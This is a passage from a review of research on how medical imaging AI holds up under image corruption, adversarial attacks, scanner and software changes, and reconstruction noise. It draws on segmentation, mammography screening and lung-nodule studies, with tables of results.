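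This makes corruptions comparable in appearance, but not in how likely they are in a clinic. For a uniform patch of tissue centred in a 400 HU soft-tissue window, a calibration offset of 5 HU, the usual limit in daily quality control, gives an SSIM of about 0.9997, too mild for level 1. White noise with a standard deviation of 15 HU, unremarkable in a routine abdominal scan, gives about 0.39 with the usual SSIM constants, which is beyond level 5. A whole slice would score higher, because it contains strong edges and the air around the patient stays black. Even so, a benchmark graded this way leaves out small calibration faults and treats ordinary CT noise as extreme.

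Simulated corruptions can also fail to match the equipment that produced the images. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 pretrained image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features for other programs to use) on dermoscopy pictures, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. One of its five corruptions was Rician noise, which arises in MRI when the scanner's software takes the magnitude of a complex signal, but none of the three image types is produced that way.

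### Which degradations do the most harm

Three more studies tested segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. Most researchers score it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (Shet, Liang and Zhang, 2026) tested nnU-Net, the standard segmentation network, on degraded brain MRI scans. *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (Basu, 2026) both tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines whatever the user marks with a point or a box.

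| Study and task | Most harmful | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mielcarz and colleagues: brain and tumour outlines, MRI | Ghosting, then Rician noise | Blur, bias field, Gibbs ringing, contrast |
| Shet and colleagues: tumour outlines, MRI | Bias field, blur | Noise, contrast |
| Li and colleagues: prostate outlines, MRI | Stepwise motion | Rayleigh noise |
| Basu: spleen outlines, CT | None of ten | All ten |
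| Cui and colleagues: outlines in five datasets | Motion in retinal scans, light reflections | Not ranked |
| Cui and colleagues: finding a named structure | Compression, Gaussian noise | Not ranked |
| Cui and colleagues: answering questions | Motion blur, Gaussian blur | Not ranked |

Which artefacts do the most harm depends on the model and task. Noise was the second most harmful of seven artefacts for the brain segmentation network tested by Mielcarz and colleagues, but barely affected the one tested by Shet and colleagues. Part of this difference comes from the noise levels. The weakest noise in the Mielcarz study had a standard deviation of 7% of the full brightness range. The strongest in the Shet study had a standard deviation of 20% of that of brightness within the brain, which is a lower noise level unless the standard deviation within the brain exceeded 35% of the range. Standard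 nnU-Net training also includes noise, blur and contrast changes, so that network had already trained on similar images.

Comparing several models on identical images removes this problem, but the order still varies. Mielcarz and colleagues applied seven artefacts to scans of 95 patients from six Nigerian centres, then measured how well each of five pretrained encoders preserved the pattern of similarities among patients. K-space spikes greatly changed the features of every encoder except 3DINO. Ghosting and Gibbs ringing barely affected three encoders but severely affected the other two. More training data did not guarantee stability, since NeuroVFM, trained on 5.24 million scans, was much more sensitive to spikes than 3DINO, trained on about 100,000.

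Motion seems the most likely to be a common problem, since ghosting, stepwise motion and motion artefacts each had the largest effect in a different segmentation test in the table. In the Mielcarz study, the outlines drawn on ghosted scans had a Dice score of 0.79 against those drawn on the clean scans at the mildest setting, and 0.69 at the strongest. In the Li study, stepwise motion cut the score on prostate MRI from 0.639 to 0.453, while Rician noise cut it only to 0.591. Ghosting and stepwise motion displace or duplicate anatomy, which alters the edges that a segmentation model has to follow and changes the image by more than a small L-infinity bound allows.

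Averages can hide such a weakness. In the Li study, SAM's mean Dice score across all corruptions and six datasets fell only from 0.621 to 0.613. The breakdown by corruption can also mislead because it mixes datasets of different difficulty. Poisson noise has by far the lowest score, 0.321, but the researchers applied it only to a set of microscope images on which SAM also scored 0.321 without noise.

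Basu's results look the most reassuring. Across 1,051 CT slices from 41 scans, none of the ten simulated scanner differences changed SAM's mean Dice score of 0.9145 by as much as 0.01, and noise and blur slightly improved it. The stronger noise had a standard deviation of 25, presumably on the 0–255 scale, or about 39 HU. A typical change to a pixel would then be about three times the common attack limit of 8/255. But in this test, the user's box, which shows the model where to look, came from the correct outline. If the spleen's cross-section were an upright ellipse, simply filling in its box would score 0.88 without using the image. Real spleens are less regular, but the box still reveals much of the outline. A hospital would need another way to draw the box, and that method might be more sensitive to noise.

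Cui and colleagues conclude that tests using general corruptions understate the danger, since 9 of the 15 most harmful corruptions in their segmentation tests were specific to medical imaging. But they tested only 19 types, so the worst 15 include all but four. With the best training method, medical corruptions did more harm than general ones on three of the five datasets (one of skin images and two of eye images), but less on endoscopy and brain MRI, the only radiology dataset.

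The clearest result is that the way developers adapt a model to a new task affects how much performance it loses. Retraining the whole network led to an average loss of 0.025 in intersection over union, an overlap score similar to Dice. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, led to a loss of 0.048. LoRA did worst for both segmentation models tested, a more consistent finding than any ranking of corruptions.

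Models that combine images and text varied even more. MedGemma 1.5, adapted with LoRA to mark a named structure in an image, succeeded on 69.2% of clean images and 29.0% of corrupted ones. Among models that answered questions about images without any adaptation, Gemini 2.5 Flash (since superseded) was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on corrupted ones, while the original MedGemma lost 3.1. Caption scores hardly changed, but they are based on matching words, so a wrong diagnosis in an otherwise matching sentence might barely lower them.

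### Confidence under degradation

A model that becomes less accurate on a poor image could still be safe if its confidence fell too, but Shet and colleagues found that confidence hardly fell. Under their strongest bias field, nnU-Net's average Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose by about 25%, while its uncertainty estimate rose by only 5%.

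They also trained three copies of the network with different random seeds and measured how much the copies disagreed. Disagreement rose by 23% under the strong bias field and by 31% under strong blur, so it is a better warning sign than any single network's confidence. However, measuring it requires three training runs of about 29 hours each, and it located errors within an image less accurately as the degradation worsened.

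Image corruption can make a classifier's probabilities less accurate even when it still ranks patients well. Lin and colleagues found that classifiers built on MedGemma and MedSigLIP still separated diseases well on corrupted dermoscopy images, but their calibration errors rose by 0.113 and 0.094. For LLaVA-Med on retinal photographs, the average rise was 0.128 and the worst was 0.418. Calibration was much more stable on chest X-rays, where no rise exceeded 0.038. If a hospital refers every patient above a fixed probability, such a change could sharply alter the number of referrals even if the AUC stayed the same.

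### When a simulated fault stands in for a real one

Training on simulated faults can improve benchmark scores without making a model generally better. Li and colleagues trained part of a segmentation network on corrupted images, and it reached a mean Dice score of 0.719 on corrupted test images, compared with 0.613 for the original SAM. On clean images it scored 0.620, no better than SAM and worse than its own score on corrupted images. On one set of skin images, it scored 0.809 on the clean versions and 0.911 on the corrupted ones. This is probably because the training scored the network's outlines only on the corrupted version of each image. Much of the benefit could be lost on a real scanner whose images look cleaner than the simulations.

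Moving to a different hospital can also reduce performance more than simulated faults do. In Shet and colleagues' study, the strongest simulated fault lowered nnU-Net's Dice score by about 0.02. On 450 new cases from the BraTS-GoAT challenge, which tests whether tumour segmentation carries over to different groups of patients, Dice scores were 0.050 to 0.095 lower than in the team's internal tests. The comparison is loose, because the challenge entry averaged five networks and ran with different settings. Still, the networks often missed small tumours separate from the main one, and adding blur or shading to familiar scans would not necessarily reveal this.

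The same caution applies to Lin and colleagues' chest X-ray results. A classifier built on LLaVA-Med had an AUC of 0.723 on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, but 0.504, about the same as guessing, on images from another hospital. The hospitals differed in patients and labelling as well as equipment. Controlled degradation keeps the patients and labels fixed, so it isolates the effect of one change, provided that the simulated change resembles a real one.

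### Finished systems beside radiologists

Most of these studies tested research models. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024) tested a more developed one in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Deep Learning Bone Age Algorithm to Clinical Image Variation Using Computational Stress Testing*. The algorithm, which estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, had won an international challenge in 2017. Its average error was 6.8 months on the challenge images and 6.9 months on a separate collection, so it generalised well by the usual test of external validation.

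The team then rotated and flipped the images, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, inverted black and white, and added the marker showing which hand it is. On the separate collection, 19 of 33 such changes significantly altered the share of errors large enough to matter clinically. Some of the changes are drastic, but they do occur. For example, X-ray files can arrive as negatives, and software that misreads the header will show them inverted. These changes can happen without an attacker or a new scanner, and a developer could test all 33 in an afternoon.

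Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center studied whether people cope better than AI with the same degraded mammograms, and presented the results at the European Congress of Radiology in 2025. According to their abstract in ESR's *Research Presentation Session*, they simulated five common quality problems on 80 screening mammograms, 40 of which showed cancer. The problems were lower spatial resolution, more quantum noise, more correlated noise, too little contrast, and too much contrast.

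They anchored severity to professional judgement. One level was the poorest quality that radiologists still accept, and another was realistic but unacceptable. Thirteen breast radiologists from five countries and two commercial AI systems then assessed the images. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) gives the AUCs and the share of images on which each reader made the same decision about recalling the patient as at reference quality:

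| | Radiologists | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, reference quality | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| AUC, acceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AUC, unacceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Same decision, acceptable quality | 83% | 75% | 80% |
| Same decision, unacceptable quality | 82% | 68% | 78% |

Both AI systems became less accurate even on images that a radiologist would accept, so a department's usual visual check would not catch the problem. The radiologists' AUC did not change. Their decisions changed on 17% or 18% of images, but that percentage hardly depended on image quality, and people are not perfectly consistent even when they read the same image twice. Software normally gives the same answer for the same file, so degradation probably accounts for all of the changes in the AI systems' decisions.

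The sample of 40 cancers and 40 other cases is small, so an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06, although comparisons of the same cases at different image qualities are more precise. For recall decisions, only System A on unacceptable images differed significantly from the radiologists. System B was more accurate on the worst images than the radiologists were on the best ones, so greater sensitivity to image quality does not necessarily make an AI system less accurate than radiologists.

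A scale based on what radiologists accept could also be too lenient for software on some faults and too strict on others. In *How does image quality affect radiologists’ perceived ability for image interpretation*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, fifteen radiologists chose the most degraded version of a mammogram that they would still interpret, on a scale from 1 (the original) to 7. They accepted very little change in contrast, with median choices of 1.5 to 2, but went as far as 3 for correlated noise. An AI system might be more sensitive to the noise than to the change in contrast.

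Radiologists are not always more robust than AI. In mammograms from ordinary screening, *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) found that radiologists' specificity fell by 1.3% for each standard deviation increase in breast compression force, while the AI's did not change significantly.

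## Does robustness to attacks carry over to real degradation?

Researchers can test whether resistance to attacks also protects against ordinary image faults by training two networks on the same images, using adversarial training to teach only one to resist attacks, and then degrading the test images for both. Mouton and colleagues did this with five collections of small medical images. They also investigated what ordinary networks learn that makes them so easy to attack.

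### Patterns that predict the diagnosis but break under attack

A network uses any pattern in its training images that helps it predict the label. Mouton and colleagues call such a pattern a robust feature if it still indicates the right class after the most harmful change within ε, and a nonrobust feature if that change makes it indicate another class. The outline of a kidney would easily survive a change of 4/255, but a faint texture might not.

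To find out whether nonrobust features carry real diagnostic information, they built a training set in which nothing else matched the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image that it classified correctly, they picked a class at random.
3. They altered the image by up to 4/255, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent, until the network assigned it to that class.
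4. They gave the altered image the random class as its new label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on the original test set, with the true labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with the labels shuffled. An X-ray of healthy lungs might be labeled "pneumonia". The visible anatomy doesn't predict the label, so the new network can do better than guessing only by using nonrobust features.

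It was 59.2% accurate on PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue seen under a microscope, compared with 11% for guessing. On the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, it was 81.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Nonrobust features therefore help predict the class of new images from the same source, and a network that ignores them loses useful information.

### Attack-resistant networks on corrupted images

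Mouton and colleagues then trained networks to rely mainly on robust features. They used a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(y, f(x)\big) + \beta \,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the worst change found, δ*, alters the network's output probabilities, and β, here 5, is the weight on this second term. The attacks used in training again stayed within 4/255.

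Both kinds of network then classified MedMNIST-C images, which have simulated corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) on PathMNIST and the retinal scans of OctMNIST.

| Test images | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, adversarial training | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
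| Corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| Attacked at 4/255 | About 0% | 57.5% | About 0% | 59.0% |

This is the best direct evidence that adversarial training can help with other kinds of degradation. On corrupted OctMNIST images, the ordinary network did barely better than guessing among four classes, while the adversarially trained one still got most images right. Adversarial training also gave the best results under corruption on the CT and ultrasound collections, but not on PneumoniaMNIST.

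Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on clean PathMNIST images and raised it by 20.9 points on corrupted ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than 37% of images were as degraded as the benchmark's corrupted images are on average. For OctMNIST, the threshold is 24%, and few radiology departments would tolerate that many badly degraded images.

The table also shows that accuracy in practice can be lower than accuracy under attack. The attack-resistant PathMNIST network did worse on corrupted images than on attacked ones. Corruptions such as strong blur can change pixel values by far more than 4/255.

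The attack also would not have helped anyone choose between ordinary networks, since all of them scored practically zero. That score can be misleading, because on PneumoniaMNIST even the network trained only on nonrobust features did well on corrupted images. The patterns it relied on failed under attack but survived the benchmark's noise, blur and compression.

Mouton and colleagues averaged their results over all corruptions, which could hide a drop in performance on low-contrast images like the one Ford and colleagues found with everyday photographs.

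The images were also only 32 pixels wide. Shrinking a chest CT slice 350 mm across to that size would make each pixel 11 mm wide, larger than many lung nodules. The corruptions were artificial, and no network in the comparison had trained on them. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training on them could narrow the gap. They repeated the work at ε = 8/255 but tested only accuracy on clean images, so it is unknown how a larger ε would affect the benefit under corruption.

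### Lung nodules on low-dose CT

In *No Surprises*, Liu, Setio and colleagues (2020) compared adversarial training with training on ordinary noise, using full-size CT scans. In their lung nodule detector, one set of networks marks everything that might be a nodule, and a second-stage network rejects the false alarms. They retrained only the second stage, using 6,488 scans with different kinds of extra examples.

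They tested each version on 174 difficult scans from their own collection and 272 from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a US study of low-dose CT. The score is the share of nodules found, averaged over seven false-alarm rates ranging from one per eight scans to eight per scan.

| Extra training examples | Own collection | NLST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial noise | 90.1% | 85.6% |
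| Random Poisson noise | 92.0% | 86.3% |
| Artificial nodules chosen to be hard | 91.2% | 87.9% |

Adversarial noise improved detection on real scans, but random noise improved it slightly more on both sets. The differences between the two are small compared with the uncertainty of each score, roughly 5 to 9 points either way, so their order could easily change with other patients. The table does rule out a large advantage for adversarial noise.

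In a stress test on noisier images, the order was reversed, and adversarial training protected the network against strong simulated Poisson noise better than training with Poisson noise did. On patches containing real nodules, the original network's average confidence fell from 0.86 on clean patches to 0.78 with Poisson noise and 0.25 under attack. After adversarial training, it was 0.91 in all three conditions. After training with Poisson noise, it was 0.86 on clean patches, 0.80 with Poisson noise and 0.78 under attack.

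However, Liu and colleagues added the Poisson noise to the finished images pixel by pixel, so it lacked the texture that reconstruction gives to real CT noise. Higher confidence is also less informative than a higher detection rate, because a network can become more confident about everything. The average confidence on patches without nodules also rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues did not test metal or motion artefacts.

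Projected gradient descent produced both the adversarial noise and the hard artificial nodules. To make the nodules, it adjusted the input of an image generator, rather than pixels, until the generator drew a nodule that the detector tended to miss. Many of these nodules were small and hazy, a type that is rare in training data. Training with these anatomically plausible nodules improved detection more than training with adversarial noise. At one false alarm per eight NLST scans, the detector found 53.7% of nodules without extra training, 64.9% after training with the noise and 74.4% after training with the hard nodules.

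### Images from another hospital

Images from a new hospital are a harder test than simulated noise because many things change at once. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, then tested them on 22,433 from another collection, ChestX-ray8.

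Han and colleagues wanted to train a network on attacked images without the usual loss of accuracy on clean ones. Most image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network according to their average and spread. They gave their network two sets of these layers, one for clean training images and one for attacked images, and shared all the other weights. On CheXpert, this network was about as accurate as an ordinary one.

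On the external X-rays, the attack-resistant network again roughly matched the ordinary one, but was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. A network with conventional adversarial training, which had one set of normalisation layers, did worse. Resistance to attacks therefore brought no visible benefit at the new hospital. Han and colleagues note that pixel intensities differed considerably between the two collections, a shift that a robust model ought to handle. But the patients and labelling may have differed too.

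The attack-resistant network seemed to rely on more sensible parts of the image, but it was no more accurate than the ordinary network on outside images. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most influenced each answer, from 0 (useless) to 5 (clearly points to the disease). For chest X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary network and 2.69 for the attack-resistant one, which had two sets of normalisation layers.

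The second set of layers may not improve protection against attacks either. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that it worked well against attacks on kidney tumour slides, but no better than conventional adversarial training.

Research on everyday photographs had already given reasons to doubt that resistance to artificial changes would carry over. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. More accurate models usually do better on any new test set, so they defined effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

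$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is a curve fitted to ordinary models. A model with ρ = 0 does as well on the shifted test set as an ordinary model with the same acc₁.

By this measure, robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to naturally different photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, though it did not always work.

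Adversarially trained models did better on neighbouring video frames, which look almost identical to people but can still receive different labels. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame near a chosen one. On the two video collections, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But they had lost so much accuracy to begin with that the ResNet-50 models among them were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version. The networks of Mouton and colleagues became more accurate on corrupted images in absolute terms, which is a stricter test than effective robustness.

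### Attacks and noise in image reconstruction

Neural networks can also reconstruct images from a scanner's raw measurements. They are particularly useful when the scanner collects less data than simple reconstruction needs, to shorten an MRI scan or reduce the radiation dose of a CT scan. In reconstruction, researchers can add worst-case noise and random noise of the same overall size to the same measurements, which makes comparing their effects much cleaner than in classification.

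In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks and found that almost invisible perturbations could produce severe artefacts, some of which a doctor might mistake for anatomy. They also inserted small symbols and letters into the images to see whether fine details survived, and changed the amount of data collected, as a scanner operator might.

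Antun and colleagues observed that networks that were very stable in one respect tended to be very unstable in another, though they judged this from a handful of example images. Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, was highly unstable under tiny perturbations, yet it preserved the symbols well. It was also the only one of five networks to produce better images when given more data, while three others got worse. A ranking by resistance to attack would have put Deep MRI near the bottom despite these strengths.

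They had attacked only the neural networks and then fed the same perturbations to classical methods, which naturally coped better. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked each method separately. For a reconstruction method Rec, true image x₀ and exact measurements y₀, they looked for

$$\max_{\|e\|_2 \le \eta} \big\| \text{Rec}(y_0 + e) - x_0 \big\|_2$$

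where e is the added noise and η limits its total length. Their classical method was total-variation minimisation, which favours images made of smooth regions with sharp edges. The table gives average reconstruction errors, as a percentage of the image, for knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection from New York University. The added noise was 2.5% of the measurements.

| Method | No added noise | Random noise | Worst-case noise |
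|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39% | 8.65% | 12.96% |
| U-Net | 8.18% | 8.27% | 9.84% |
| Tiramisu network | 7.97% | 8.07% | 10.16% |
| Iterative network | 7.08% | 7.22% | 9.20% |

Worst-case noise raised the error 15 to 22 times as much as random noise did. Total variation was the most sensitive to both kinds of noise and the U-Net the least, but the order of the other two methods depended on the kind of noise.

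On simulated MRI data from images of ellipses, total variation and the U-Net had almost equal errors under attack but responded very differently to random noise. With 8% worst-case noise, their errors were 20.7% and 20.4%, respectively. Random noise of the same size raised the error of total variation by 5.1 points and that of the U-Net by only 0.8.

Genzel and colleagues also found that protection carries over in the other direction. Adding random Gaussian noise to the training data made reconstruction networks more resistant to worst-case noise. They suspected that training on noiseless data explained some of the earlier failures. It can't explain all of them, because AUTOMAP, one of the unstable networks that Antun and colleagues tested, was trained on noisy data.

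CT provides another counterexample. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) attacked four networks trained on measurements with simulated Poisson noise. Learned Primal-Dual performed best of the four on ordinary low-dose data but worst under attack. A perturbation limited to 1% of the measurement range multiplied its typical error by about 20, compared with about 2 for two classical methods, total variation and filtered back projection. An evaluator who chose a method by its resistance to attack would have picked one of these classical methods, which gave the poorest images under the simulated low-dose conditions the networks were built for.

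Gandikota and colleagues also computed single perturbations that each damaged images of patients not used in the search. Like Finlayson and colleagues' adversarial patches, these perturbations came from optimisation, not from a scanner fault. Gandikota and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size.

Only Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compare attacks with a real change in image acquisition. They attacked four MRI reconstruction methods on ten fastMRI knee images, and each method was vulnerable to perturbations computed against it. VarNet, the leading network, looked the least robust, but they caution that the search for perturbations may have found the true worst case for some methods and not others.

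They then used the same kinds of method, trained or tuned on fastMRI, to reconstruct 18 knee scans from Stanford. The Stanford slices were 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, which makes them noisier, and the scanner recorded the knee as a whole volume instead of slice by slice. Structural similarity fell by a similar amount for all the methods, so those that were best on fastMRI generally remained the best. Performance on clean images predicted how the methods ranked on the Stanford scans better than performance under attack did.

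Darestani and colleagues got this result only after adjusting the Stanford data by hand. The data also had a different resolution in k-space, and VarNet was particularly sensitive to that difference. A hospital that installed the network without this step could have had poor images because of a mismatch that tests with small perturbations would not reveal.

Even a stable reconstruction may not prevent a wrong diagnosis. Genzel and colleagues fed reconstructed images of handwritten digits to a classifier and found perturbations that changed its answer while leaving each digit perfectly readable. This happened with both the classical reconstruction method and the neural networks.

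### Where transfer has support

The case that adversarial robustness carries over to real degradation is strongest for fine, random noise. Ford and colleagues predict this from geometry, and Liu and colleagues observed it in their stress test. Even there, training with ordinary noise did at least as well on real scans as adversarial training, and it takes much less computation. Mouton and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about ten times as much.

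The evidence that robustness to attacks carries over to blur comes mainly from everyday photographs and from averages over many corruptions of very small medical images. The evidence from photographs suggests the opposite for changes in contrast. Han and colleagues' chest X-ray results give no reason to expect a benefit at a new hospital.

None of these medical studies reports separate results for metal artifacts, patient movement or calibration drift, and none compares a diagnostic classifier's accuracy under attack with its accuracy on scans of similar patients from several known scanners.

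## Observation of radiology AI across scanners, software and settings

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial AI system from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 breast screening examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland, dated April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The screening service had recalled 5.0% of the women, but Mia would have recalled 47.7% at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance.

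### A software upgrade that tripled recalls

Mia ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95, but its threshold was wrong for these machines. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, which made all five Grampian machines. But the company had never evaluated Mia on this Hologic model.

The researchers gave Kheiron some of the Scottish images, including 200 confirmed cancers, and Kheiron raised the threshold from 0.1117 to 0.2938. Even with the new threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study period on four of the five machines, at different times. Mia itself had not changed. The researchers found the explanation in the image files' headers, which showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

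| Monthly recall rate | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The next table gives the results for 45,444 examinations not used for calibration. Routine screening had detected 303 cancers in these examinations, and sensitivity is the share of those cancers that the AI also found.

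| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, one threshold per software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia missed 21 more of those cancers but avoided about 16,000 recalls of women whose screening had found no cancer. It would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds.

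This is good evidence that the upgrade caused the jumps. A change in which women attended is unlikely to explain them, because the machines were upgraded at different times and the human reader's recall rate hardly changed. But the study covers one product in one region, and it does not show which of the upgrade's several image enhancements mattered.

### Why the threshold fails when the ranking survives

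Suppose an upgrade changes each score s to g(s), where g is an increasing function, so a higher score before the upgrade is still higher after it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same. The share of women above a fixed threshold t does change:

$$P\big(g(s) \ge t\big) = P\big(s \ge g^{-1}(t)\big)$$

If the upgrade raises scores, keeping the old threshold has the same effect as lowering it before the upgrade. The threshold is then wrong, even though the model can still distinguish cancers from healthy breasts.

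A simple model shows how large the effect can be. In it, the scores of healthy women and of women with cancer follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.95. A threshold that recalls 10% of healthy women then finds 85% of cancers. If new software raises every score by three-quarters of a standard deviation, the AUC stays at 0.95, but the same threshold recalls 30% of healthy women and finds 96% of cancers. If the software lowers every score by that amount, the AUC is again unchanged, but the threshold recalls 2% of healthy women and finds 62% of cancers.

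A clinic would soon notice a threefold rise in recalls. A fall in scores is more dangerous because the missed cancers may go undetected until women develop symptoms or return for their next screening. A radiologist who also reads the images may not catch them all. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no prompt.

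Adversarial tests are poorly suited to predicting this kind of error. To predict how an upgrade will affect recalls, an evaluator needs to know how far and in which direction it shifts all the scores together. Accuracy under attack does not measure that shift.

### Three machines in one Swiss programme

Scores can fall as well as rise. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme that used three kinds of machine. The software gives a score from 0 to 100. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the software's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

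| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found by screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Examinations flagged, shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged, shared threshold | 60 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 21 of 33 |
| Machine's own best threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Examinations flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
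| Cancers flagged, own threshold | 58 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 25 of 33 |

With a shared threshold, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines, all of which radiologists had found. The programme and its radiologists had not known that the scores differed by machine. A radiologist who reads images from all three might find a score of 20 reassuring, although it is unusually high for a Philips image.

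Separate thresholds reduced the number of flagged examinations by almost a third overall, but eight Philips cancers still went unflagged. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some machines. The evidence for the lower scores is strong, since the difference appears across thousands of examinations and remains after adjustment for age, breast density and family history. The evidence that the software also ranks Philips images less accurately is much weaker. When cancers diagnosed within a year of a negative screening were included, sensitivity at the separate thresholds was 77% for Philips and 88% for Siemens, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, so the results for new patients may be worse.

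### The case for stable performance

The largest study with contrary evidence tested the same product as the Aberdeen researchers, Mia. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, ran it on 275,900 examinations from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines in the UK and Hungary. They simulated replacing the second of two human readers with Mia. If Mia and the first reader disagreed, the simulation used the human arbitrator's original decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the second reader's.

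For each manufacturer, double reading with Mia was at least non-inferior to two human readers on recall rate, cancer detection, sensitivity and specificity, meaning that the study could rule out a relative loss of more than 10%. The share of examinations that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the total human workload would have fallen by 30% to 45%.

This workflow hides much of a threshold error, because a human decides every case on which Mia and the first reader disagree. At the 48.3% recall rate seen in Grampian, Mia would have disagreed with the first reader on at least 43% of examinations. The final recall rate might have stayed acceptable while the arbitrators had far too many cases to read.

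Mia's results without a human partner are therefore better evidence of stability. Across the three manufacturers' machines in the UK, its specificity ranged only from 89.2% to 89.9% and its sensitivity from 76.9% to 79.9%. These figures pool ten years of examinations, so a temporary jump after an upgrade might not show. Kheiron paid for much of the study, and several of the researchers worked there.

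The two studies can both be right. Kheiron set the thresholds for the large study using other patients' data, and Mia's training included images from all four manufacturers. In Grampian, Mia read images from a machine made by a familiar manufacturer, but nobody had checked the threshold on that type of machine, and the machine's software then changed. Knowing the manufacturer is not enough to tell whether a threshold will hold.

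### Exposure settings and calibration

Images also vary on a single machine because its settings change from patient to patient. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* compared seven factors, including tube voltage, X-ray exposure and breast thickness, across 28,278 mammograms, 324 of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within a year. William Lotter's team tested the 11 best models from a public competition and an ensemble of all 11.

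The factors were associated with differences of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 in specificity. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* gives the ensemble's overall specificity as 76.9%, against 88.7% for the radiologists. For each standard deviation increase in exposure, the ensemble's specificity fell by 4.5 points, which means 45 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, while the radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. Higher tube voltage was associated with slightly better specificity for both.

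Higher X-ray exposure normally means less noise, so a test that only adds noise to images would not reveal this weakness. But the exposure itself may not be the cause, because machines usually raise it for thick or dense breasts, which are harder to read. The researchers adjusted for several clinical factors, but they did not image the same breast at two exposures.

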